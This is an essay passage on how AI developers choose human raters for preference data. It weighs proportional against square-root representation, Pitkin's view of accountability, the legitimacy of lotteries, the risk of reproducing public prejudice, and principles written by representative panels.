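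Different questions may call for raters from different populations. For example, Kenyans are the people to ask whether a phrase offends Kenyans. A developer can use their answer fully only if the model can respond differently in different places. Otherwise, the developer has to decide whose preference becomes the default.

### Equal votes and extra places

Once a developer has chosen a population, it must decide whether each person or each group should count equally. Hadfield and Konya's index starts from "one person, one unit of representativeness", which gives every group places in proportion to its size. Their alternative, based on square roots, gives small groups more. Suppose a country consists of three groups that make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the population, and that 60%, 20% and 10% of their members prefer answer A. A pool of 100 raters would look like this:

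| Rule | Places for the three groups | Pooled preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 90, 8, 2 | 56% |
| Square root | 69, 21, 10 | 47% |
| Equal groups | 33 or 34 each | 30% |

Allocating places in proportion to group size gives each person an equal say. Under the square-root rule, a member of the smallest group has almost seven times as much influence as a member of the largest. That would be hard to defend in a vote, but Hadfield and Konya justify the rule as a way to measure opinion. Under certain assumptions about how much opinions vary, it minimizes the largest relative error for any group.

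Extra places for small groups make it more likely that someone notices a problem. Coyne points out that people outside a group may not anticipate how an answer could harm its members, so for this purpose a wide range of raters matters more than the right proportions. Suppose one in five members of the smallest group would spot a particular harm, and nobody else would. The chance that at least one rater spots it is 36% with two raters from that group and 89% with ten.

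But if the developer then takes a majority vote, the other raters will outvote whoever noticed the harm. Extra places help only if raters can report a harm separately and someone investigates the report.

A developer can recruit ten people from the smallest group to learn its views more precisely, then weight their ratings so that together they count as two. This keeps everyone's influence equal, but it doesn't protect a minority that loses every vote. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule if they can expect to be in the majority on other issues. A small religious group might never be in the majority, at least on questions about religion, which is an argument for giving it extra influence or exempting some matters from a vote.

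González Barman and colleagues suggest slightly over-representing marginalised groups as an experiment, to see how far this changes a model's answers. Someone would still have to choose the groups, and the extra places for a group may go to its most powerful members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises the work of the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who gave the example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones.

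### Resembling people and answering to them

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished resemblance from authorisation and accountability, which people also expect of a representative. Authorisation gives someone the right to act for others, and accountability lets those others demand an explanation or remove the person. Pitkin objected that a view of representation based on resemblance left "no room for representation as accountability".

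Her objection applies especially strongly to raters. A Kenyan nurse in a rater pool may closely resemble other Kenyan nurses, but they didn't choose her, don't know that she has the job and can't replace her. She may also not know that she is supposed to stand for them, since her task is only to choose the answer she prefers.

How much Pitkin's objection matters depends on what the ratings are for. It matters little if raters only supply evidence about what nurses think, because nobody needs a mandate to answer an opinion poll. But if a company claims that its raters decide on the public's behalf, their resemblance to the public isn't enough to justify that claim.

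Some theorists reply that a lottery can itself give people authority, as it does with juries. Coyne relies on a similar idea. But a jury's authority also comes from the laws that set up the lottery and require people to serve. A company that recruits volunteers through a survey website has neither the public's agreement nor a real lottery. According to Equality by Lot's *Minipublics beyond representation* (2019), the philosopher Cristina Lafont holds that even a perfectly representative and well-informed group must still persuade the general public that its decision is the best one.

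Raters who resemble the wider population can be valuable even when that resemblance gives them no authority to speak for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge considers such resemblance useful in particular circumstances, including when people distrust those in charge or haven't worked out what their interests are. Both conditions plausibly hold for chatbots. Few people have settled opinions about how an AI should discuss abortion, and no political party campaigns on the question, so raters from varied backgrounds may raise concerns that a company's staff would miss.

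Accountability would have to come mainly from the company, which could publish its instructions to raters, report what the raters preferred and explain why it departed from their choices. Without such measures, talk of representation can mislead. Chasalow and Levy describe how George Gallup promoted his polls as a "sampling referendum" that gave ordinary people a voice, although the polls had close links to market research and also served businesses, the press and political parties. The people he polled had no control over how anyone used their answers.

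### The case against matching demographics

Critics of demographic recruitment can point out that demographics predict values poorly, as Wightman and colleagues' European results suggest. A pool of raters could match a country on age, gender and region and still lean heavily to one side on abortion.

A perfectly representative sample could make things worse, because the public may be uninformed or unjust. If most people in a country believe a false rumour about a minority, representative raters will tend to prefer answers that repeat it, and better sampling would only reproduce the prejudice more accurately.

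González Barman and colleagues therefore argue that racist and sexist values should not guide the instructions raters receive, and propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for deciding what to exclude. They acknowledge that people dispute how to interpret the Declaration, and ask who would define the range of reasonable views. That range would be hard to define on abortion, for example, where one side appeals to a right to life and the other to a woman's right to decide about her own body.

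The best reply to these criticisms is that someone's values will shape the model anyway. A developer that doesn't plan who its raters should be still selects them through its choice of vendor and pay, and the resulting pool overrepresents people the industry already reaches. These raters may be as uninformed and prejudiced as the public, but nobody has checked whether they are.

Developers can also deal with ignorance and injustice without giving up on representative raters. They can give raters reliable information and time to think, or leave factual questions to experts. They can set written limits that no majority of raters may override, much as constitutions protect rights from majorities. Critics can read and challenge those limits, but they can't do the same when a company quietly removes raters whose opinions it dislikes.

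This reply shows that an unplanned pool isn't neutral, but not that census quotas are the best plan. If demographics are poor predictors of views on abortion, a developer could ask raters for those views and compare the answers with a good national survey. That would let the developer correct the imbalance on abortion more directly, but each divisive subject would need its own check.

Alternatively, a representative group could write the principles, and other people or an AI could apply them. González Barman and colleagues propose that a diverse panel should decide the principles behind raters' instructions, and Coyne observes that in Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, the AI extended the public's judgement instead of the designers'. Raters who apply such principles need to be skilled and to follow them faithfully more than they need to be representative. The principles would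 have to be specific, since people who agree that a chatbot should be fair about abortion may still disagree about whether an answer that calls the law too strict is fair.
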